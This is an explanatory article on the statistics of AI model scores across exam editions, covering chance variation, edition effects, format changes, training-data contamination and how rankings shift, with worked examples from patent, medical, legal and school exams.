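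OpenAI's o1 gained about as much from the easy exam as the panel did, scoring 0.95 against its long-run average of 0.82. The locally installed Llama 3.1 8B, which was barely better than guessing, scored 0.58 against an average of 0.55. An easy exam does little to raise the score of a model that guesses, and it can't raise a strong model's score above 100%. The additive formula is therefore an approximation, and it works best away from both ends of the scale.

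Over the twelve years o1 averaged 0.82 ± 0.07. The 0.07 is presumably the standard deviation across papers, since it fits the range of o1's scores, from just above 0.70 to 0.95. For 40 independent statements, chance alone would give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{40}} \approx 0.061$$

Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of 0.035, or 3.5 points, for everything else. This figure is uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from twelve papers is imprecise. The observed standard deviation is compatible with any true value from about 0.05 to 0.12, including the 0.061 expected from chance alone.

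Grouping could also explain the difference, because all four statements in a problem concern the same legal situation. Under the formula for clustered questions, a correlation of only 0.11 between answers within a problem would raise the variation expected by chance from 0.061 to 0.070, enough to account for the whole difference.

It is unclear whether o1's answers were that strongly correlated. By the study's most detailed count, o1 got six statements wrong in 2024, spread over five of the ten problems. Six errors scattered at random would affect 4.9 problems on average, so the errors on that exam did not cluster within problems. Khera and colleagues point out that five of the six errors fell in the first half of the legal part, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

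Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best candidate for a real interaction between model and edition. It averaged 0.75, but its scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.93, and it came first in 2018 and 2022, the only two years in which o1 did not. For a model with that average, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 22 points over twelve papers. Sonnet's range was 33 points, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. GPT-4o's range was only 18 points, compared with about 24 expected by chance. Because there were thirteen set-ups, one unusually variable model is weak evidence of an interaction.

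Explaining the two years in which Sonnet led doesn't require an interaction either. If o1 got 82% of all such statements right and Sonnet 75%, Sonnet should still beat o1 by chance on two or three papers out of twelve, because each paper has only 40 statements.

Khera and colleagues also suggest that scores change from year to year because the number of complex, multi-part questions changes, and they name 2015 and 2021 as years with several. This is consistent with o1's score of 0.75 in 2021 but not with its 0.88 in 2015, which was above its average.

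### Twenty-two models on two Spanish papers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Spanish Medical Intern Resident (MIR) Examination*, Luengo Vera, Ferro Picón and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the MIR, Spain's residency exam. The published percentages imply 205 scored questions in 2024 and 204 in 2025. Two editions are too few to measure edition effects in general, but the results show clearly what all the models have in common.

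Of the 22 models with a total for both years, 21 did worse in 2025. The median fall was 4.0 percentage points.

| Model | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miri Pro | 97.6% | 95.6% | −2.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.6% | 92.6% | −3.0 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 94.1% | 93.6% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 88.2% | −5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.7% | 88.7% | −4.0 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 |
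| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 81.9% | −8.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.3% | 86.3% | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.6% | 61.3% | −16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.7% | 35.8% | +5.1 |

When models' scores shift by a similar amount between editions, their ranking stays the same, but scores from different editions can't be compared directly. In both 2024 and 2025, o1-mini scored about three points higher than GPT-4 Turbo. But comparing GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 score (89.3%) with o1-mini's 2025 score (89.2%) would make the two look equally good.

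Luengo Vera and colleagues suggest that the fall may reflect two questions in the 2025 exam that they had altered to catch memorised answers. Those questions can't be the main cause, since getting both wrong would lower a model's score by only one percentage point.

Chance could explain much of the fall in scores. For a model that gets 87% right, the difference between two papers of this length has a standard error of 3.3 points, so a fall of four points is not unusual. The fact that 21 models' scores fell is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because the models all answered the same questions. If the 2025 paper happened to include a few more questions that are hard for models, nearly all the models' scores would fall together. Still, four of the 22 changes (those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Amazon's Nova Pro) were outside the 95% range for two random papers, and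 chance alone would produce about one. This suggests that the 2025 paper really was harder for models, though only slightly.

Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose recorded fall of 34 questions is far too large for chance, the study gives no sign that one year's exam suited particular models. If we exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 1B, which was close to guessing in both years, the changes of the other 20 models have a standard deviation of only 1.9 points around their average. The figure would be 3.5 if each model had answered its own random questions. It can be smaller because much of the luck in which questions were asked affected all the models alike, and is therefore already part of the average fall. With all 22 models included, the standard deviation is 3.8, close to the 3.6 that chance would then predict.

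### Newer models on Chinese and Japanese papers

Nearly all the models in the Spanish and patent studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models.

*Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and ChatGPT-5.2, both released in December 2025, on the 2024 and 2025 written papers of the Chinese medical licensing exam. Each paper has 600 questions in four units of 150. The researchers entered every question once, in Chinese, into the companies' web chat services. They turned on the models' reasoning modes and told the models not to search the internet.

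| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 546 (91.0%) | 568 (94.7%) |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 536 (89.3%) | 536 (89.3%) |
| DeepSeek's lead | 10 questions | 32 questions |

ChatGPT-5.2 got the same total on both editions. DeepSeek answered 22 more questions correctly on the later one, a gain of 3.7 points, which is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference between two such exam papers. This is fairly good evidence that something other than the choice of questions contributed to its gain.

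DeepSeek's lead was not statistically significant on the 2024 paper ($p = 0.33$) but was on the 2025 paper ($p < 0.001$). This difference in significance does not show that the lead grew, which needs a separate test. The lead grew by 3.7 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points if we treat all the scores as independent, which gives $p \approx 0.11$. The models answered the same questions, so a paired test would have a smaller standard error and might make the result borderline. The data are compatible with a lead of three or four points in both years.

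Most of the increase in DeepSeek's lead came from Unit 2, which covers the heart, urinary system, muscles and bones, and hormones. Its lead in that unit went from one question to 17, accounting for 16 of the 22 questions by which its total lead grew. The blueprint gives Unit 2 the same number of questions every year, so a change in the mix of units can't be the reason. Either the 2025 questions on those subjects suited DeepSeek or the increase was due to chance.

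Wang and colleagues used difficulty ratings based on the error rates of people practising on a Chinese exam-preparation app. By that measure, the 2025 exam was harder, with 258 difficult questions compared with 214 in 2024. If each model had kept its 2024 success rates on easy and difficult questions, both would have lost a little under one point in 2025, but neither did.

An exam can also have too few questions to distinguish a difference between editions from chance. In *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology*, Takeshita, Kawazu and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models on the written part of a Japanese specialist exam for dentists who interpret X-rays and other scans. The written part has 50 questions each year. The society that runs the exam doesn't publish the answers, so four certified specialists wrote an answer key. They couldn't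 agree on one of the 2020 questions and dropped it.

| | 2020 (49 questions) | 2021 (50) | 2022 (50) | Observed standard deviation | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42.9% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 67.3% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 78.0% | 72.0% | 4.0 | 6.0 |

All three models' scores varied less from year to year than they typically would across random sets of 50 questions, even though GPT-4 reached the exam's 70% pass mark only in 2021. All three did worst in 2022, scoring four to six points below their averages. That may be an edition effect, or there may simply have been a few questions that all three found hard. Three exams of this length are too few to tell which.

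The models ranked in the same order every year because the differences between these generations were large. The smallest was GPT-5's lead over GPT-4, which shrank to two questions in 2021. Takeshita and colleagues found this lead barely significant over all 149 questions combined ($p = 0.049$).

### A change of format in Peru

Doctors applying for specialist training in Peru take exam papers of about 100 questions each. *PeruMedQA* (Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten medical language models on 8,380 questions from 13 of these exams, set between 2018 and 2025. The collection covers 83 combinations of exam and year, so it gives a much firmer estimate of how much scores vary than two or three exam papers can.

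One of the weaker models, BioMistral-7B-DARE, averaged about 32%. Its scores on the same exam had a standard deviation of 5.5 points from year to year, compared with 4.7 expected from chance. The difference is statistically significant ($p \approx 0.02$), and subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 2.9 points that chance doesn't explain. A second weak model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points compared with the same 4.7 expected from chance.

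The reason is probably the format. Until 2022 the questions had five options. From 2023 they had four, so Carrillo-Larco and colleagues added a fifth, "none of the above", to keep the odds of a lucky guess the same. The added option was never the right answer. Pooled over all 13 exams, the two models' scores changed as follows:

| | 2018–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B-DARE | 31.5% | 32.8% | +1.3 |
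| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 36.8% | 25.9% | −10.9 |

The two models' score changes between editions differ by about 12 points, more than eight times the standard error of that difference, and the models' ranking reverses. One plausible cause is that Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B often chose the extra option. The questions also changed, but new questions alone probably wouldn't lower one model's score by 11 points and leave the other's unchanged across 13 exams. Anyone who compares editions therefore has to check that their formats match, including any changes the researchers made.

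Questions that none of the models could answer made up nearly the same share of the 2025 questions (2.9%) as of the 2018 questions (2.5%). The study describes such questions as more frequent in recent years, based on the fact that 21% of the 190 in the whole collection came from 2025 and 15% from 2018. But the collection contains more questions from 2025 (1,400) than from 2018 (1,100).

### Are hard papers for people hard for models?

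The Chinese difficulty ratings suggest that the papers that are hard for human candidates are a poor match for those that are hard for AI models, so exam boards' statistics may not reliably predict how a model's score will change between editions. Polish data allow a longer comparison.

*LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka et al., 2025) collects almost 19,000 closed questions from Polish national exams in 154 subjects, from school mathematics to vocational qualifications in mining and forestry. It compares four language models' scores with human candidates' results year by year.

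On the middle-school exams, pupils and models both had their lowest averages in 2019, but pupils did best in 2018 and models in 2017. In the school-leaving biology exam, the pupils' average fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the models scored 76% in 2018 and 77% in 2023. In mathematics, the pupils' average fell from 41% to 17%, while the models' scores stayed between 30% and 38%.

These comparisons have a serious weakness, which Jassem and colleagues acknowledge. The pupils' results include open questions, whereas the models answered only the closed ones. A harder set of open questions would lower the human average without affecting the models' scores. Different pupils also sit the exam each year, while the same model takes every paper.

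The comparison is even looser for the professional exams, because only the number of candidates who passed is published. A pass rate can change sharply when many candidates are close to the pass mark, even if the average score hardly moves. A falling pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the exam has become harder for a language model.

Some score differences between editions come from mistakes in the exam. Jassem and colleagues looked for questions on which a model gave the official answer a very low probability, and found an error in the key of a 2018 vocational exam on vehicle maintenance. The question asked about a loyalty programme limited to certain customers, and the key listed "insolvent" instead of the right answer, "strategic". Every competent model loses a mark to an error like that, so scores fall but the ranking doesn't change.

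### What remains after chance

The table below compares the observed spread with the spread expected by chance. For exams with more than one model, the standard deviations are pooled. The last column is based on subtracting the chance variance from the observed variance. All spreads are in percentage points.

| Exam | Models | Editions | Questions per edition | Range of scores | Observed spread | Expected by chance | Left over |
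|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European patent pre-exam, legal part | OpenAI o1 | 12 | 40 | just over 70% to 95% | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| European patent pre-exam, whole paper | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 80 | 61–83%, 60–79% | 7.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Japanese oral radiology | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 | 3 | 49–50 | 36–43%, 62–74%, 72–80% | 4.7 | 6.5 | none |
| Spanish MIR | 22 models | 2 | 204–205 | 31–98% across models | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
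| Chinese medical licensing | DeepSeek-V3.2, ChatGPT-5.2 | 2 | 600 | 91–95%, 89% twice | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Peruvian specialty exams | BioMistral-7B-DARE | 4–7 per exam | about 100 | 11–51% across exams | 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Peruvian specialty exams | Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 4–7 per exam | about 100 | 15–58% across exams | 7.1 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

In the patent, Japanese and BioMistral rows, chance accounts for more than half of the variance. Excluding the Llama row, which the change of format inflates, the variation that chance doesn't explain ranges from 0 to 4.7 points, and about 3 points is a reasonable working figure. Most of the individual estimates are very imprecise because they rest on so few editions. The two patent figures may also be too high, since any correlation within the groups of four statements would count as chance.

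Leftover variation of 3 points between editions matters most for long papers. For a model that scores 85% on 100 questions, it widens the 95% margin from ±7.0 to ±9.1 points. On a 600-question paper, it widens the margin from ±2.9 to ±6.5, because extra questions from the same edition don't average out that edition's difficulty. The ±6.5 margin may be too wide for the Chinese exam, where the leftover variation was small, but two editions are little evidence for either figure.

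Rankings change much less than scores between editions. On the whole patent papers, one model's lead over the other varied no more than expected by chance. On the Spanish papers, most models' scores fell by similar amounts. DeepSeek's lead grew in China, perhaps because the change of edition affected the models differently, but the evidence is borderline. Only the change of format in Peru clearly affected some models more than others. When the format stays the same, the edition effect is a good reason not to compare one model's 2024 score with another's 2025 score, but a much weaker reason to distrust the ranking on a single paper. The small number of questions is a bigger source of uncertainty in that ranking.

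The same number of questions gives a more precise estimate of a model's general score on an exam when they come from several editions. If a model's accuracy is 85% and its scores vary between editions with a standard deviation of 3 points, beyond the variation due to sampling questions, then 600 questions from one edition give a standard error of about 3.3 points, while 100 questions from each of six editions give about 1.9.

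## Whether older editions flatter the models

Averaging over several editions makes a model's score more precise, but only if the older papers are as fair a test as the newest one. A model that takes a 2018 paper in 2026 may have seen the questions during training. If so, its score is too high, and adding more old papers doesn't correct this, because their scores are all off in the same direction. Other differences between old and new papers can make the score too low.

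### How an old paper differs from a new one

The most discussed difference is contamination. Much of a model's training data comes from the web, so in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) checked how much of two Polish exams a search engine could find. They searched for each question from the autumn 2023 editions of the LEK, which medical graduates must pass to practise, and the PES, the certification exam for specialists. For the LEK, they then had a language model read the pages the search returned.

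Of 194 pages found in the search for LEK questions, 169 contained the question or an equivalent one, but only 36 (19%) contained the correct answer. Many of the others belonged to paid study sites, which show the question but hide the answer from non-subscribers. For the PES, none of the top search results contained both a question and its answer. Far fewer people take the PES, so there is less study material online. Developers may have collected pages that this search missed, but material from a mass exam is probably more common in training data than material from a specialist one.

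Outdated answer keys, by contrast, lower models' scores on older editions. Until the end of October 2023, European patent law treated a letter from the patent office as delivered ten days after posting. It now counts as delivered on the date it bears, so a model that applies today's rule gets some older deadline questions wrong. Medical guidelines change too. In the Polish study, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which human and AI graders disagreed, and set three aside because the official answer contradicted current medical knowledge. New tests can also contain outdated answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, included an official answer on acute rheumatic fever from a 2017 source that a 2020 guideline had replaced.

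Telling a model the year of the exam probably wouldn't solve this. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models what a guideline from a named earlier year recommended. They were 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current guidelines.

Exam formats also change. The Spanish residency exam, the MIR, had five options per question up to its 2014 edition and has had four since. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 68% with five options and 70% with four. Mistakes in collecting old papers can affect scores much more. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues left the 2017 MIR out of their main analysis because the answers on which all four of their models agreed matched the collected key only 36% of the time, compared with 85–93% in every other year. From the scores alone, the 2017 exam might have looked very hard.

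Finally, exam boards reuse questions. Lasik and colleagues note that LEK questions reappear in consecutive years, sometimes slightly altered. A new edition may therefore contain questions that a model has already seen.

### The before-and-after test

A model's training data contains little or no material from after a date called its training cutoff. The standard way to check for contamination is to compare the model's scores on exam editions from before and after that date. If the model does worse on the later editions, memory may have helped it on the earlier ones.

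*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that a model's published training cutoff usually describes pre-training, the first stage, and that developers can add newer material in later stages. An exam is therefore sure to be absent from the training data only if it took place after the model's release.

Even with the right dates, a fall in one model's score proves little. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared scores on the 2019–2024 editions of JEE Advanced, an Indian entrance exam, with scores on the May 2025 edition. GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower on the new questions, OpenAI's o3 4.7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower. With 190 new questions, a score of around 80% has a margin of error of almost six points, so each of these falls could be due to chance. The 2025 exam may also have been harder, which would have lowered all three scores.

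Scores can also be higher on questions from after a model's cutoff. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 59.3% on questions from before its cutoff and 77.8% on later ones, but there were only three later questions.

A better test adds a second model whose exposure doesn't change between the two editions. Suppose that model A's training data ends in June 2024 and model B's in January 2026. Both take the October 2023 and October 2025 papers, which have 200 questions each. (The numbers are invented.)

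| | October 2023 | October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (could have seen only the first) | 88% | 79% | −9 |
| Model B (could have seen both) | 90% | 86% | −4 |

On its own, A's fall of nine points looks like strong evidence of memorisation. But B could have seen both papers and still fell by four points, which suggests that the 2025 paper was harder. If $b$ is the edition effect and $g$ is the number of points that memory adds, the two changes are

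$$\Delta_A = (b_{2025} - b_{2023}) - g, \qquad \Delta_B = b_{2025} - b_{2023}$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the edition effect:

$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B = -9 - (-4) = -5 = -g$$

Memory would then account for five of A's nine points. Economists call this method difference in differences.

The estimate is much less precise than the scores it comes from. If A and B disagree on 10% of the questions in each edition, the estimate's 95% margin is about ±6 points, so even these results are compatible with no memorisation. Detecting a five-point effect with 80% power would require a little over 600 questions on each side of A's cutoff, or about three papers before and three after.

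The method also assumes that a harder exam lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when their scores are far apart. In the Indian data, the openly downloadable models scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher on the 2025 questions, but this may not rule out a harder exam. These models scored about 30 points lower than the leading ones, and questions that trouble a strong model may already have been too hard for a weak one.

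The estimate of five points is also right only if memory helped B equally on both papers. If study sites had two years to copy the 2023 questions and only three months to copy the 2025 ones, memory probably helped B more on the older paper. Part of B's fall is then due to memory too, and the estimate is too low. A model with a cutoff before both exams would avoid this problem.

Human candidates' results can be used in place of model B's. If the candidates' average also fell by four points, the subtraction is the same. This comparison is weaker because different people sit each edition and because papers that are hard for people aren't reliably hard for models, as the Polish school exams showed.

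When a test never changes, it is hard to find suitable comparison models that could not have seen its questions. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried to divide 12 models by whether they could have seen the questions in each of 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, all 12 could have. In a larger set of 69 models, the unexposed ones were few, old and weak, so nobody could separate the effect of exposure from the effect of ability. Recurring exams suit this comparison better because they have new questions every year.

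Whether scores fall after a model's training cutoff also depends on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of questions from dated mathematics and physics papers. When models had to fill in blanks in the original abstracts, most did worse on papers from after their cutoffs. Three models from 2024, for example, lost 3.5 to 5.3 points. On new problems that a language model had written from the papers' theorems, accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher for papers from after the cutoff. A tester who rewrites or translates an exam may therefore find no fall even if the original questions were in the training data.

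### Polish and Spanish results

Lasik and colleagues tested directly whether models had memorised the wording of exam questions. They showed six models the original text of each question among several altered versions and asked them to pick the original. The questions came from the spring 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of the LEK and its dental counterpart, the LDEK. The method gives a lower and an upper estimate, up to 16 points apart, of the share of questions a model has seen. The table shows the midpoint, rounded to a whole percentage.

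| Model | Spring 2015 | Spring 2020 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| PLLuM-12B | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9% | 6% | 10% |
| MedGemma-27B | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Meditron3-70B | 10% | 12% | 12% |

The researchers treated the 2026 edition as too recent to have leaked, but the quiz flagged an average of about 14% of its questions, the same as for 2015. The quiz therefore seems to flag about one question in seven even when a model can't have seen the question, so the 2015 result is no evidence of memorisation.

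It isn't strong evidence against memorisation either. With 200 questions per edition, a difference of less than about seven points between a model's figures for two editions could plausibly be due to chance. The quiz also tests only whether a model recognises a question, and the web search suggests that the answers are much harder to find than the questions.

The researchers also plotted the models' scores on the English versions of both exams by edition and saw no decline in recent years. In several cases, the 2025 results were close to the 2020–2024 average, and 2026 did not stand out. This makes a large memory effect unlikely, but the charts could hide a small one. Most study material for these exams is presumably in Polish, so the English versions may work like the reworded questions in the *Test of Time* experiment. Reused questions would make new exams look more like old ones, and outdated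 answer keys could cancel out a gain from memory. The study's 21 models have different cutoffs, so a difference-in-differences analysis of the same data would be more informative than the charts.

The Spanish study separates the models' release dates from the exam date more cleanly. Candidates sat the 2025 edition of the MIR on 24 January 2026, after the release of all four models that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested. The older editions have 1,358 scored questions in total and the new one has 194.

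| Model | 2018–2024 editions | 2025 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 76.8% | +1.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 77.8% | +4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.2% | 78.9% | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6% | 65.5% | +3.9 |

All four models did better on the exam paper they could not have seen. However, each change has a margin of six to seven points, so the data don't exclude a real fall of about five points for Gemma-3-27B. The four results are also not independent, because they come from the same 194 questions. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues acknowledge that one new exam can't show whether the questions were easier or the models remembered less. The average scores of the 2025 candidates might have helped, but they were not yet available. A model trained after January 2026 could serve as the comparison, since it could have seen all eight exam papers.

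### When models and papers don't match

A study can use the before-and-after test only if it records which model took which exam and when each came out. In *From knowledge to judgment*, Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out to do this for the Chinese nurse licensing exam, with 15 models and 9,800 questions from 2022 to 2025. According to the abstract, each model took only exams held after its release.

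The results table doesn't fit that rule. All 11 models in it have a score for the year they came out, and six of them came out in the second half of that year. Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, for instance, have release dates in the last quarter of 2023 and scores for 2023, which would follow the rule only if the exam took place at the very end of the year. The methods section describes a weaker condition, that a model had to be publicly available before the evaluation period. That condition doesn't establish whether the exam came before or after the training cutoff.

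The researchers compiled 2,200 to 2,600 questions for each year from official preparation materials, exam guides and practice banks, rather than using complete exam papers. Some of these sources may have been online long before that year's exam.

All ten models with scores for more than one year did better in the later years. From 2024 to 2025, seven models gained between 2.9 and 4.4 points. Such similar gains are consistent with easier questions in 2025. But the researchers used whichever version of a model was current, so GPT-4's 2023 score comes from its March 2023 version and its 2024 score from the June 2023 version. The gains may therefore reflect better models, easier questions or both. The study's headline figure, a rise in the top score from 47.0% in 2022 to 78.8% in 2025, has the same problem because it compares GPT-3.5 on one set of questions with Qwen2.5 on another. These results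 don't show that the scores are inflated, but the study can't serve as a test of models on unseen exams.

### How much memory can change a ranking

Memorisation leaves the models' order unchanged if it helps them all equally, as an easy exam does, but it can change the order if it helps some more than others. To measure such differences, Xiao and Cheng used the answers of 47 public models to 3,691 questions from four general benchmarks, with each question asked in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original than on the paraphrase.

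The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 means the same order), and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect severe contamination. When the researchers added a model that others had deliberately trained on the test questions of a mathematics benchmark, it fell 17 places once the wording changed. Among the public models, the advantage from memory was at most 3.5 points in 95% of cases, although one model gained about 16 points on one benchmark.

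These models date from 2024 or earlier and range from very weak to strong, so a high correlation is little help in comparing two close competitors. The method also misses models trained on paraphrases, and Xiao and Cheng warn that reinforcement learning can hide memorisation in reasoning models.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve current models only the answer options of medical questions, many from licensing and entrance exams, and asked the models to reconstruct the questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of them and the weakest model 9.3%. In the normal multiple-choice test, the models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct.

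That difference is probably not all due to memory, because distinctive options make a question easier both to guess and to answer. Even if it were, memory would add only about 2 points to the best model's overall score ($0.268 \times 7.4$) and 0.7 to the weakest model's, making the gap between them about 1.3 points too wide. This calculation leaves out questions that a model remembers but can't reconstruct. An extra 1.3 points doesn't matter when comparing the best and weakest models, but it would matter between the top two, which Nananukul and Kejriwal could not separate statistically.

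Faulty answer keys had a similarly small effect in that study. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 552 questions that every model had answered wrongly or on which the leading four had disagreed. It judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 125 of them, but removing those 125 did not change the order of the twelve models. In *AusClinBench*, by contrast, two wrong keys among the answers marked correct for the leader would be enough to change the verdict.

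Contamination can matter much more when only some of the models could have known the answers. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) had models forecast real events, some of which had happened before the models' cutoffs. The ranking on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with the ranking on 94 questions about later events, and Claude Opus dropped from second to ninth. Chance explains part of this, since 94 questions is a small sample and about half of them were not in the original set. The same problem can arise with exams when an edition falls between two models' cutoffs, because only the model with the later cutoff could have seen it. Comparing the models on editions that both or neither could have seen removes most of that advantage.

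### One fresh paper or many old ones

Some researchers would give most weight to exam papers that were not in any model's training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that test designers release new questions on a fixed schedule and report scores separately for questions released after a model's training cutoff. The strongest reason is that confidence intervals don't account for contamination. If a model has memorised a paper, the interval is narrow but centred on the wrong score, and testing the model on more memorised papers narrows it further.

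The opposing view is that a single fresh paper is too short to rank anyone. If two models disagree on 10% of the questions, the gap between them has a standard error of 2.2 points on one paper of 200 questions and 0.8 on eight such papers. The older papers then give the better estimate, on average, unless memory favours one of the models by more than about

$$\sqrt{2.2^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 2 \text{ points}$$

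Xiao and Cheng's results suggest that most differences in contamination are smaller than two points, at least among older models. When developers keep their training data secret and the models have very different training cutoffs, a larger difference is more plausible, and the fresh exam paper deserves more weight.

Gemma led MedGemma by 2.7 points on the seven older editions of the Spanish exam but trailed it by 1.0 on the new 2025 edition. This 3.7-point change, a difference in differences, could mean that Gemma had remembered more of the older papers. But its margin of error is about ±5 points, so chance is enough to explain it. Anyone who accepts only the 2025 paper has to discard 1,358 questions on which Gemma did better overall and choose between the models on MedGemma's two-question lead.

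## How often the order of the models changes

Gemma and MedGemma swapped places on the newest edition of the Spanish residency exam, but one swap is little evidence of how common swaps are. A table of 14 models' scores on ten editions of the Brazilian bar exam is large enough to count them. Two randomly chosen models in the table switch order between two randomly chosen editions nearly one time in five. Most of these swaps are between models with similar average scores.

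### Fourteen models on ten bar exams

*LegalScore* (Caparroz, Roitman and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 systems on exams for Brazilian legal careers, including ten editions of the first stage of the bar exam, from the 32nd (June 2021) to the 41st (July 2024). Law graduates must pass the bar exam to practise. Its first stage is held three times a year and has 80 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

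Between October and December 2024, nine researchers entered the questions by hand, one at a time, always with the same Portuguese prompt, and counted the first answer. Depending on the model, they used the developer's own site, Poe (a service that gives access to many models) or LMArena (a public site for comparing models). Every model got the mark for any question the exam board had annulled. The models are all at least two years old, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the table still shows how an order changes.

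The scores below are published counts of correct answers out of 80. The totals and the bottom row are new calculations from the full table.

| Model | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 | Total (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 64 | 67 | 70 | 75 | 66 | 69 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 676 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 64 | 71 | 63 | 67 | 65 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 69 | 664 |
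| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 58 | 66 | 63 | 70 | 61 | 58 | 58 | 59 | 58 | 611 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49 | 52 | 59 | 61 | 66 | 61 | 57 | 59 | 64 | 65 | 593 |
| Sabiá 3 | 37 | 58 | 66 | 64 | 67 | 61 | 53 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 589 |
| Amazônia AI | 59 | 56 | 61 | 64 | 63 | 52 | 50 | 58 | 47 | 66 | 576 |
| Grok 2 | 51 | 58 | 60 | 43 | 67 | 55 | 59 | 56 | 58 | 57 | 564 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41 | 47 | 41 | 43 | 41 | 46 | 34 | 48 | 45 | 51 | 437 |
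| Average of all 14 | 50.8 | 53.4 | 56.6 | 56.4 | 60.3 | 56.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 559.9 |

Sabiá 3 and Amazônia AI come from Brazilian companies, which trained them on Portuguese text and information about Brazil.

The average score ranged from 63% on edition 32 to 75% on edition 36. Once we subtract the variation within individual models' results, the edition effect has a standard deviation of about 3 points, the same as the working figure from the other exams.

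### Who came first

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o on five editions, lower on three and the same on two. Its average lead was 1.2 questions per paper. The ten leads (1, 0, −4, 7, 8, 1, 2, −2, 0 and −1) have a standard deviation of 3.7, which gives a 95% interval of

$$1.2 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{3.7}{\sqrt{10}} \approx -1.5 \text{ to } 3.9 \text{ questions}$$

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Even after ten editions and 800 questions, we can't tell which of the two models is better at this exam. If Claude's true lead is 1.2 questions, a study would need about 76 editions, or 25 years at three editions a year, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

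Claude and GPT-4o took the top two places on eight of the ten editions, and no other model ever came first, so a single paper would usually have been enough to identify the right pair. First place also changed only occasionally on the European patent papers, where OpenAI's o1 came first in ten of the twelve years.

GPT-4o's worst result was on edition 35, where it came joint fifth, one question behind the three models that tied for second place. When scores are this close, one question can move a model several places.

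Claude and GPT-4o nearly tied on the Brazilian bar exam, but Claude did much better on two 120-question papers for federal prosecutors, getting 184 of the 240 questions right to GPT-4o's 142. That gap is about four standard errors, even without accounting for the fact that both models answered the same questions. Both scored well below 100% on the bar exam, so a ceiling effect is not the obvious explanation for their near-tie there. Claude may just be better at the prosecutors' questions.

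### Kendall's tau

To measure how well two editions agree on the order of all the models, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if the same model is ahead on both editions and discordant if the order reverses. If $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs among $n$ models, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones. For unrelated orders it is 0 on average.

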